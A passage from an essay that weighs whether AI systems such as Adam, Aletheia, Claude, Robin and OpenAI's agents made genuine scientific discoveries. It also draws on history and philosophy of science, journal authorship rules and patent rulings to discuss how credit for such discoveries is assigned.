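2. It searched for yeast genes with a similar sequence, and each match became a hypothesis that this gene produces that enzyme.
3. From a logical model of yeast metabolism, it worked out how a strain without the gene should grow when fed particular chemicals.
4. It took the right strains from a freezer, grew them with and without those chemicals, and measured their growth.
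5. It compared the growth curves with those of normal yeast to decide whether the hypothesis held up.

In 2004, the group described an earlier robot system that chose experiments by weighing their cost against how well they would separate the competing hypotheses. The researchers tested this strategy on genes whose functions they already knew. Reaching the same accuracy this way cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

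In the 2009 work, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them at the usual 5% significance level. Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers checked one group of conclusions by hand. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme that helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the proteins from all three genes and confirmed that they had the enzyme's activity.

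People chose to study yeast, built the model of its metabolism, supplied the strains and wrote the rules for forming hypotheses. Technicians restocked the robot and removed its waste. But nobody told Adam which gene to propose for which enzyme or intervened between a hypothesis and its test.

The researchers searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of Adam's 20 hypotheses. Adam had missed this evidence because its database was incomplete. The researchers conceded that the new knowledge was modest, though they thought the lysine result might solve a roughly 50-year-old puzzle.

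So Adam probably did make discoveries, but small ones of a kind its designers had planned for. BACON's critics could say that people had again chosen the variables. But in Adam's case, unlike BACON's, nobody knew all the answers beforehand, and an experiment could have shown its hypotheses to be wrong.

### Eigenweights and an unfamiliar method

Adam needed a robot because biology requires experiments. In mathematics, a proof takes the place of an experiment, so an AI system can go through the whole cycle on a computer. This may be one reason the best recent evidence for the view comes from mathematics.

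The eigenweights problem, which Aletheia solved in its general form, grew out of work by Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang. Their *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas* (2026) extends a principle, published by Friedrich Hirzebruch in 1958, that relates the volume of certain geometric spaces to values of L-functions, which encode information about numbers. In their version, the volume depends on the derivatives of an L-function, and constants called eigenweights determine how those derivatives enter the formula. The three mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights but did not know how to calculate them all.

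Feng and colleagues say the project began almost by accident. The mathematicians had submitted a problem about one family of eigenweights, whose answer they knew, to a private set of test problems. No model could solve it at first, but the models made clear progress with more computing time, and eventually one found the answer. The mathematicians liked its proof better than their own and used it in their paper.

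They then gave Aletheia the general problem, asking for the eigenweights for one family of symmetry groups, then a second, then a third. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution each time. It used tools from algebraic combinatorics, a field that uses algebra to study counting problems and that they did not know well. It adapted these tools slightly for the second and third families.

Feng wrote the text of the resulting paper, *Eigenweights for Arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (2026), because the researchers believe that only people should be authors. All the mathematics came from Aletheia. Feng and colleagues rated the paper A2, meaning essentially autonomous and good enough for a research journal. The rating came from the company that built the system, while the paper was still under submission. PNAS Nexus has since published the paper, according to the references in *Automorphic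 commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* (2026), which supports the judgment about quality.

This case is particularly good evidence against one version of the instrument view. People who use a calculator know what procedure it will follow, but here specialists did not supply the method and would not have thought of it first. The case is weaker evidence that a machine can make discoveries without specialists, since only a specialist could have asked the question. Feng also helped to lead the Aletheia project, so the same person posed the problem, worked on the system and wrote up the result. Others can check his account against the published prompts and outputs.

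Feng and colleagues don't draw the conclusion King might. They expect AI to become "a tool that enhances rather than replaces mathematicians", and they report that Aletheia made no unaided progress on most of the research problems they tried. They think its successes came more from clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge than from what mathematicians would call creativity, though they admit that creativity is subjective. In February 2026, they wrote that they knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of the top mathematics journals, but mathematicians had better candidates to consider by that summer.

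### The Riemann result and a prompt from a non-mathematician

The Riemann zeta function is a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Its zeros are the inputs that make it equal zero. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. Nobody has proved it, but by 2026 mathematicians had shown that at least about 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line.

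Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. He contributed little more than messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

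Two of the subagents developed the key mathematics, and 13 others passed ideas to them. Another 30 tried to come up with something new and failed. Two others helped write the first draft of the paper, and the rest checked the arguments. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and it recommended that a human number theorist check its work.

The proof combines a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000 with earlier research on how the zeros are spaced. Hugh Montgomery developed methods for studying the spacing in 1973, but they assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Four mathematicians later showed how to use them without that assumption. Claude built a space of functions and a rule that gives each function a positive or negative value. Zeros on the line correspond to a positive part of the space, and zeros off the line to a negative part.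 Claude then used an inequality that needs only limited statistical information about the zeros. Anthropic thinks the main step was to treat the positive and negative parts together.

The result has held up well. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, checked the proof, and the outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another employee also produced a formal proof in Lean. The best independent confirmation is *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026), which reaches the same bound by a conceptually simpler route and proves two estimates that were not in Claude's paper.

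Even a figure of 100% would not settle the Riemann hypothesis, because a few stray zeros among infinitely many would not change the percentage. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said he saw no way to get from these methods to the hypothesis. He still called the work "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution" and said the problem had needed a new idea. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the work as evidence that AI can do research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

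One finding that would count against the instrument view is a system choosing its own question, and Sutherland's remark bears on whether Claude did this. Claude moved from the question it had been given to one it could make progress on, but specialists had posed that second question long before. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and Atle Selberg later proved that a positive proportion of them do. Claude chose a good question from those already available, which is a research skill, but a smaller one than thinking of a new question.

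Mathematicians who built on the result have credited it differently. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) refers to a proof "discovered and written by Claude" that Alpöge and Furman verified. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) credits "Alpöge and Furman, using Claude". According to Anthropic, the two mathematicians became involved after Claude had its result, which fits the first description better.

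The second of these papers also gives a new proof from older methods, and raises the question of whether someone could have combined those methods 26 years before Claude. If so, Claude connected published results much as Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. The result would then look easier in hindsight, but specialists had been trying to improve this number for decades and had missed it.

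### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

People often mention the Riemann result together with one from a few weeks earlier on the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take each point of a space to another point using expressions built by adding and multiplying variables. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture, in the form Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it in 1939, was that another polynomial map can always undo a map with this property, so that no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

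In July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can check this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verified it with the proof system Isabelle. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

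Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, while a map of this size has far fewer numbers to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed.

Tao also explained why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which usually has three roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But as long as the roots are distinct, a small change to the cubic cannot swap them, so nearby pairs give different cubics. The map from pairs to cubics is therefore reversible close to any point but not overall. Surprisingly, part of this construction has the same form as ordinary three-dimensional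 space, and Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason for that.

This explanation came after the discovery. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current models provide the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought a single counterexample mattered far less than a proof of the conjecture would have, because people had valued the problem for what they might learn by solving it. But the example has already led to more mathematics. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs new counterexamples in every higher dimension, with proofs that Claude helped write.

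The Jacobian result differs from the discoveries that came from non-experts' prompts, because Alpöge and Mathew are both professional mathematicians. Anthropic says that the prompt included encouragement similar to Sumner's, but that leaves open what else Alpöge put in it. The result is good evidence that a model can find something specialists had failed to find for decades, but not that it can do so without a specialist involved.

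### What a simple prompt can hide

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, collected several claims about discoveries made without expert prompting. Its *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) quoted Anthropic on Sumner's prompts and on engineers with no security training who asked a model to find software vulnerabilities overnight and had a working attack by morning. Hiverge, a company whose system set a speed record for training an image classifier, said that domain expertise was "no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results".

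METR cautioned that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. It deferred interpreting these cases.

Training is the easiest of the three for supporters of machine discovery to answer. Claude learned from mathematicians' work, as every mathematician does. King's scale of autonomy measures how much people intervene in the research itself, so what a system learned beforehand does not lower its level. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude drew on decades of work by others, but still says that Claude found the new bound. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it doesn't show that research could continue without experts, because later models may need new human mathematics to learn from.

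Verification is a more serious problem, and it can take a lot of work. When Feng and colleagues graded 200 of Aletheia's answers to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 137 were fundamentally flawed and only 13 correctly answered the intended question. Someone without training could not have picked out those 13. Supporters can point to the Riemann result, where Claude's subagents did much of the checking and Lean confirmed the proof. But Anthropic still asked four mathematicians to look at it, and a non-expert cannot tell from a formal proof whether a theorem is new or worth having.

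The choice of problem is the hardest part of the case for supporters to defend. An expert may sense that a problem is ready to be solved, and that judgment never appears in the prompt. A company can also try many problems and announce only the ones that worked. OpenAI said that each of its ten solutions cost less than $2,000, but as Willison noted, it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Sumner's choice depended less on expert judgment, because anyone can name the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found the more manageable question by itself. But Anthropic did not say in its account how many other famous problems its staff had tried in the same way.

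## The view that a discovery has no single discoverer

People who call AI an instrument and people who credit machines with discoveries both assume that every discovery has a discoverer. Historians and sociologists of science questioned this long before language models existed, arguing that discoveries rarely have one author. Some philosophers now apply that argument to AI.

### Who discovered oxygen

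The historian Thomas Kuhn used oxygen as his main example in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Three chemists have a claim to it:

- Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the discovery.
- Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated red oxide of mercury in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Phlogiston was the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off.
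- Antoine Lavoisier described the gas in 1775 as an especially pure form of air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

If having the gas in a container counts as discovering oxygen, then everyone who bottled air discovered it. If the discoverer has to understand what the gas is, even Lavoisier may not qualify, because he believed for the rest of his life that oxygen gas formed when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the idea of caloric until the 1860s, long after oxygen had become a standard substance.

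Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. This takes time, and often more than one person. Chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and about 1777, and any more exact date is arbitrary.

Kuhn made an exception for cases where scientists already have the concepts they need, and so can recognise in the same instant that something exists and what it is. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture comes close to this exception, because mathematicians had known since 1939 what a counterexample would have to do. Anthropic's enzyme system looks more like oxygen, since nobody yet knows what it does. Much of the best evidence for machine discovery comes from mathematical questions that people had already stated precisely, so Kuhn's argument applies less well there. The answer to such a question can have a clear date, even if credit for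 it could go to several people and a machine.

### A status that others confer

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan, in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), and the historian Simon Schaffer, in *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (1986), went further than Kuhn. They argued that a scientific community decides, often much later, which event was the discovery and who made it.

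Uranus is one of Schaffer's examples. Observers had been recording it as a star since 1690. In 1781 William Herschel noticed it and took it for a comet. Other astronomers then worked out its orbit and concluded that it was a planet. Herschel still got the credit for discovering it.

Brannigan discussed Gregor Mendel, who published his experiments on peas in 1866. Few people read the paper, and most of them saw it as a study of hybrids. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported similar results. Correns credited Mendel, which stopped de Vries from claiming priority. In Brannigan's account, this dispute helped make Mendel the discoverer of the laws of heredity.

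If Brannigan and Schaffer are right, today's descriptions of AI results are provisional. Mathematicians already credit the Riemann result in two different ways, and later mathematicians may settle on either of these or on something else. Brannigan and Schaffer explain how people come to agree on a discoverer, but that agreement doesn't change what was done or who did it. Mendel's ratios were in his 1866 paper whether or not anyone called them a discovery.

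### Whether someone else would have found it

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and the sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have only one discoverer. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton reasoned that others stop working towards a result once someone publishes it, so a discovery with one author is usually one that others would also have made.

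Different scientists can make the same discovery independently. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself for centuries. He thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

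Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these show only that several people can have the same idea at the same time, not how often this happens. Merton's claim is also hard to refute, since a supporter can always say that someone else would have made a given discovery eventually.

If Merton is even partly right, though, irreplaceability is a poor basis for credit. Few individual scientists would meet that standard, so failing it wouldn't set an AI system apart from most human discoverers. Merton still thought that genius brings discoveries sooner, because one great scientist does what would otherwise take many less talented ones. An AI system could accelerate discovery in the same way. To replace scientists, AI systems would also have to supply the attention to problems that Merton's investigators provided.

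### Spreading the credit over people and systems

In 2022 the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi applied this tradition to AI. They argued that the discoverer is usually a collective, which can include machines as well as people, and that each member deserves credit according to what it contributed.

Clark and Khosrowi's main case is AlphaFold. They argue that calling AlphaFold the discoverer of a protein's structure leaves out the human work behind it. To show what is wrong with calling it a mere tool, they imagine a research assistant named Eric, who knows no biochemistry but follows instructions to work out protein structures by hand, and does it better than anyone else on the team. It would be odd to call Eric the main discoverer or to say that he contributed only what a tool does. They think the same is true of AlphaFold.

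They suggest six features for judging a contribution, and apply them to AlphaFold.

| Feature | What it concerns | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much difference the contribution made | High: many structures would have come much later without it |
| Redundancy | How easily something else could have done the job | Low: few institutions could afford to train such a system |
| Time and effort | How much work went into it | High, counting computing time |
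| Directness | Whether the work was part of this discovery or only supported research in general | High: the prediction is a large part of the discovery |
| Originality | Whether it contributed something new | Fairly high: it learned connections that people had not made |
| Leadership and independence | Who set the direction | Low: it chose neither the question nor the method |

No feature is essential, and they offer no formula for combining the scores. They suggest that AlphaFold might deserve more credit for protein structures than Alexander Fleming does for penicillin, because at least seven scientists had noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria before he did.

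Clark and Khosrowi reject the objection that AlphaFold's developers deserve the credit for whatever it does. Parents and teachers make our achievements possible, they argue, but those achievements are still ours. The developers also did not choose the method of prediction that AlphaFold learned. Clark and Khosrowi distinguish credit as a record of who contributed what from credit as a reward. A machine has no use for a reward, but leaving the machine out of the record overstates what the humans did, much as leaving out a ghostwriter overstates what the named author did.

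Their point about the record is convincing, but the redundancy score depends partly on the cost of computing. AlphaFold's share of the credit for an old result would therefore shrink as computers became cheaper, even though its part in that result stayed the same.

Spreading credit doesn't settle who is still needed. Credit is for a result that already exists, while a laboratory director deciding whom to hire needs to know who will be needed for the next one. Suppose chemists in two laboratories each pick the best molecule from an AI system's list, and each gets a quarter of the credit. If software could now choose equally well in the first laboratory but not in the second, only the second still needs its chemist. Dividing the credit more carefully wouldn't show the directors this difference, but they could find it by having the software choose without the chemist and testing its choices.

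### Crediting a system without calling it a scientist

Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, defend the simpler position that AI systems can make discoveries. They respond to philosophers who say that AI lacks the necessary competence, awareness of its own limits or broad knowledge of a field. If those critics were right, AI-driven science might still make important progress, but without discoveries. Duede and Friedman think this would force philosophers to radically change how they understand science, and they would rather change the definition of discovery. The choice matters less outside philosophy, because a drug that works is just as useful whether or not anyone "discovered" it.

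Under Duede and Friedman's definition, a discoverer succeeds in revealing or closing a gap in knowledge. Their human example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who as a doctoral student in 1967 noticed an odd, regular signal in a radio telescope's output. She couldn't explain it but kept collecting data, and the signal turned out to come from the first known pulsar. In 1974, farmers digging a well came across pieces of China's Terracotta Army by accident, and Duede and Friedman do not count that as a discovery.

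Their AI example is a system from Google DeepMind that looked for better ways to pack items of different sizes, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote short programs for choosing a bin, another program scored them, and the model tried to improve on the best ones. After about a million rounds, the system had found a new rule that avoids leaving small, unusable gaps. Duede and Friedman credit the system with this discovery because the human researchers could not have found the rule alone.

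But the system could not have reached the result alone either. People chose the problem, wrote the program that the model had to complete, and decided how to score the results. So Duede and Friedman's reason for crediting the system is an equally good reason for crediting the collective. Bell Burnell is also a doubtful example of discovery without competence, since she had a physics degree and had helped to build the telescope.

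They don't think AI systems should count as scientists or win prizes. They also accept that most current systems don't qualify as discoverers if a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, though they regard this as a temporary social barrier.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Journals have had to settle the matter while philosophers still disagree. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee ruled out chatbots as authors because they cannot be accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, took a similar position.

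Caparelli Piochi writes that accountability involves things an AI system cannot do, such as signing a copyright agreement, testifying in a misconduct investigation, losing its job for fabricating data or answering critics after publication.

An author has to meet all four conditions, so a chemist who has the central idea for a paper but refuses to approve the final version is not an author, even though the idea was the chemist's. The ban on AI authors likewise doesn't show where an idea came from.

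The gap between who is responsible for a paper and who had its ideas may grow. Caparelli Piochi considers a case in which nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer. The human authors would then be responsible for how they tested the answer, being honest about the test's limits, and deciding to publish. They could be fully accountable for the paper even if they didn't come up with its main idea and don't understand it.

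### One machine and several rulings

Patent law has produced a clearer illustration. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says that his AI system DABUS devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without a human inventor. From 2018 he applied for patents in many countries and named DABUS as the inventor. The results differed:

- **South Africa** granted a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office does not examine whether an application has merit.
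- **Australia** first went Thaler's way, when a judge ruled in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor. A higher court reversed this in 2022.
- **The United States** refused. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, because the law calls inventors "individuals".
- **The United Kingdom** refused too, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an inventor must be a person.
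- **Germany** insisted on a human inventor, but its highest civil court accepted in 2024 an application that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

So the food container has a machine inventor in South Africa and a human one in Germany, though it came about in the same way. The courts were interpreting statutes and did not investigate how DABUS worked. The British courts assumed Thaler's account was true, and the higher Australian court noted that nobody had explored whether there was a human inventor.

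The US Patent and Trademark Office has also changed its guidance on inventions made with AI. In 2024 it told examiners to use a test developed for joint inventors to decide whether a person had made a significant contribution. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. The test is now whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind.

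This gives applicants a reason to play down what the AI did. If a system supplied the whole idea and a person only saw that it was good, there may be no legal inventor and so no patent. A human name on an American patent is therefore weak evidence that a human had the idea. The official description of AI as an instrument is a rule for handling applications, not a finding about any particular invention.

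### Recording what the AI did

Authorship and inventorship don't show where ideas came from, so several researchers want a separate record that does. *From Formulation to Articulation* recommends that mathematical papers describe the AI's part in posing the question, finding the solution, checking it and explaining it. It distinguishes three cases for the question: people posed it, the AI changed it in an important way, or the AI came up with it after receiving only broad guidance. Claiming the third requires good evidence of what people first told the system.

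The paper rejects dividing credit by percentage, such as 60% human and 40% machine, because time spent, number of proof steps and originality would all give different figures, and because a human's reduction of a problem may make the AI's lemma possible. It also suggests that as results become easier to generate, being first to a result may bring less credit, while posing problems and checking and explaining results may bring more.

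Records will be harder to keep when many agents and organisations share the work. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research tasks to pass along chains of people and AI agents at different institutions, all of whom will need compensation for their part. They call for shared systems that assign credit and track liability along the chain.

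Payment would give participants a reason to insist on detailed records, but also to exaggerate their own contributions. Logs that the software keeps automatically during the work would be more reliable than statements written afterwards by people who already know what would satisfy a journal or patent office.

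## Who did the decisive work: three cases from 2026

Some people call AI an instrument, some credit it with discoveries, and some divide the credit. They disagree about four things: who did the decisive work, whether the result was new, whether it was useful, and whether research could continue without researchers. The most direct evidence of who did the decisive work comes from logs that software keeps during the research. Three prominent cases from 2026 show how much can be established about that question when the records are incomplete.

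A step is decisive if the result depended on it and a substitute would have been hard to find. Filling the dishes is necessary in many experiments, but it usually isn't decisive because most laboratories have several people who can do it. Noticing that one measurement looks odd can be decisive even if it takes only a second. A result can have more than one decisive step, and different contributors can take them.

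### Drug candidates from Robin and Co-Scientist

Drug repurposing means finding new uses for existing drugs. It suits language models because the relevant evidence is spread across thousands of papers, and no one person has read them all. Laboratories can also usually buy the drugs and test them on cells fairly quickly. Both of the systems described in Nature in May 2026 tried drug repurposing.

FutureHouse's Robin combines agents that search the literature with an agent that analyses experimental data. Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *Robin* (2025). They gave it a disease to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, in which tissue at the back of the eye deteriorates and older people gradually lose their central vision. The work went as follows:

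1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of support cells in the retina to clear away debris. It suggested a laboratory test for this and some drugs to try.
2. People ran the test.
3. Robin analysed the measurements and picked out a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
4. Robin proposed checking how the compound changed the activity of the cells' genes. People did the experiment, and Robin's analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.
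5. Robin proposed more drugs. People tested them, and ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, did better than the first compound.

Robin supplied the hypotheses and the experimental plans, while people chose the disease and did all the laboratory work. The analysis is harder to assign because Robin carried it out, but Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that its data agent still relied on prompts carefully written by specialists. A prompt that specifies which cells to exclude and what to compare already contains some of the judgment involved in interpreting the data.

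Robin's developers claim a 200-fold saving in time. This can only cover the steps that Robin does itself, which all take place on a computer. People still had to obtain the drugs, grow the cells and run the tests, and using AI to choose a drug doesn't make cells grow faster. If a project needs 100 days of reading and analysis and 100 days in the laboratory, doing the first part 200 times faster cuts the total from 200 days to 100.5, which is only about twice as fast.

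Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist gave experts a larger part in choosing what to test. Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues explained in *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (2025) that some of its agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks them through pairwise comparisons. In one project, it looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts selected five of the 30 candidates to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and three had some effect.

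The success rate of three out of five reflects both Co-Scientist's list and the experts' choice from it. Nobody tested the 25 drugs that the experts passed over. If those would have done just as well, the experts added little and Co-Scientist's list was the decisive step, but if most would have failed, the experts made up for a mediocre list. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, so judging Co-Scientist's contribution also requires knowing how often a specialist would have succeeded by picking five plausible drugs without it.

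The instrument view fits Co-Scientist's leukaemia work fairly well, since people set the question and chose among the results. It fits Robin less well, because Robin interpreted one experiment and used the interpretation to choose the next. No one showed in either case that specialists would have missed these drugs without the system, so both systems may only have sped up the discoveries.

### An enzyme search with an open brief

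Anthropic's biologists gave their agents more freedom than this, because they named neither a disease nor a mechanism. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they gave Claude a single research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar proteins. Nobody intervened during the 21-hour search. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

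The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside it, and filed 19 reports for people to read. The finding came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

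Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists had already found the enzyme in an unusually large virus. The agent's contribution was to notice the arrangement around it, made up of the repeats and a partner gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests they have a function. But Constantin reports that the scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the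 mechanism.

An agent noticed the pattern, and by Anthropic's account nobody had told it to look for repeats. That was the decisive step in this work so far, but it seems to have depended heavily on luck. Anthropic ran the search ten more times, and none of those runs found the pattern.

The ten failures leave the search's success rate uncertain. If each run had a 26% chance of finding the pattern, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The true chance could therefore be anything from almost nothing to roughly one in four, assuming the extra runs used the same set-up as the first. Even if only one run in 20 succeeded, a company could repeat the 21-hour search until it worked, and human biologists also owe many findings to luck. But an unreliable search makes it more important that somebody recognises the one good report.

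People contributed to that recognition, although Anthropic says its researchers provided only the instructions and the experiments. The agents filed 19 reports for human review, and the company followed this one up in the laboratory and announced it, so someone must have decided that ART was worth the effort. How hard that decision was depends on how the reports ranked the findings and whether the other 18 looked equally promising.

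Human expertise may also have shaped the result before the search began. Anthropic formed the group in the spring of 2026 as one team that works on everything "from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". If biologists taught the model what an interesting cluster of genes looks like, their judgment helped produce the result even though the brief doesn't mention it. The announcement describes the group's approach as agents collaborating with people at every step, but it also says that Claude "autonomously discovered" ART.

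Mestre claims that his unpublished doctoral research contains the same finding, which raises a different doubt. He told CNN, in an email that Scripps News quoted, that the overlap went beyond two groups studying related proteins.

His work could have reached Anthropic's result if staff read his conversations with Claude, or if the conversations became part of the model's training data. Anthropic's denial addresses what its team learned, but a complete answer would also have to cover the model's training, since a model can learn an idea that nobody on the team has seen.

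The ten failed runs count slightly against copying, because a model that had simply memorised Mestre's finding would probably have produced it more than once. The agent's log also records an ordinary route to the result, from raw DNA to counting to a literature search. Neither point is strong, because training on a few conversations might make a model only a little more likely to look in the right place, and its written account would not necessarily include why it looked there.

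Mestre has not published his finding, so outsiders cannot currently establish whether it is the same. They also cannot establish whether his conversations influenced the model. But other biologists were already looking in this area. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

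The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, which tends to smooth the motion out, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The density is set to 1. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep moving smoothly. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

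In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem statement, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four ways to win the prize. Two are to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and two are to prove that it can break down. The proofs of breakdown may include an outside force.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had shown that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. Mathematicians can easily write down a motion whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force needed to produce it, but that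 force would normally become infinite too. The difficult part was to find a motion in which the enormous terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

OpenAI's account of the search gives both people and agents something to do:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new model, which was still in training, to work on all the open ones and on some problems that they considered easier.
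2. They gave each version of a problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They found a blowup that needs no outside force.
4. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof.
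5. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it.

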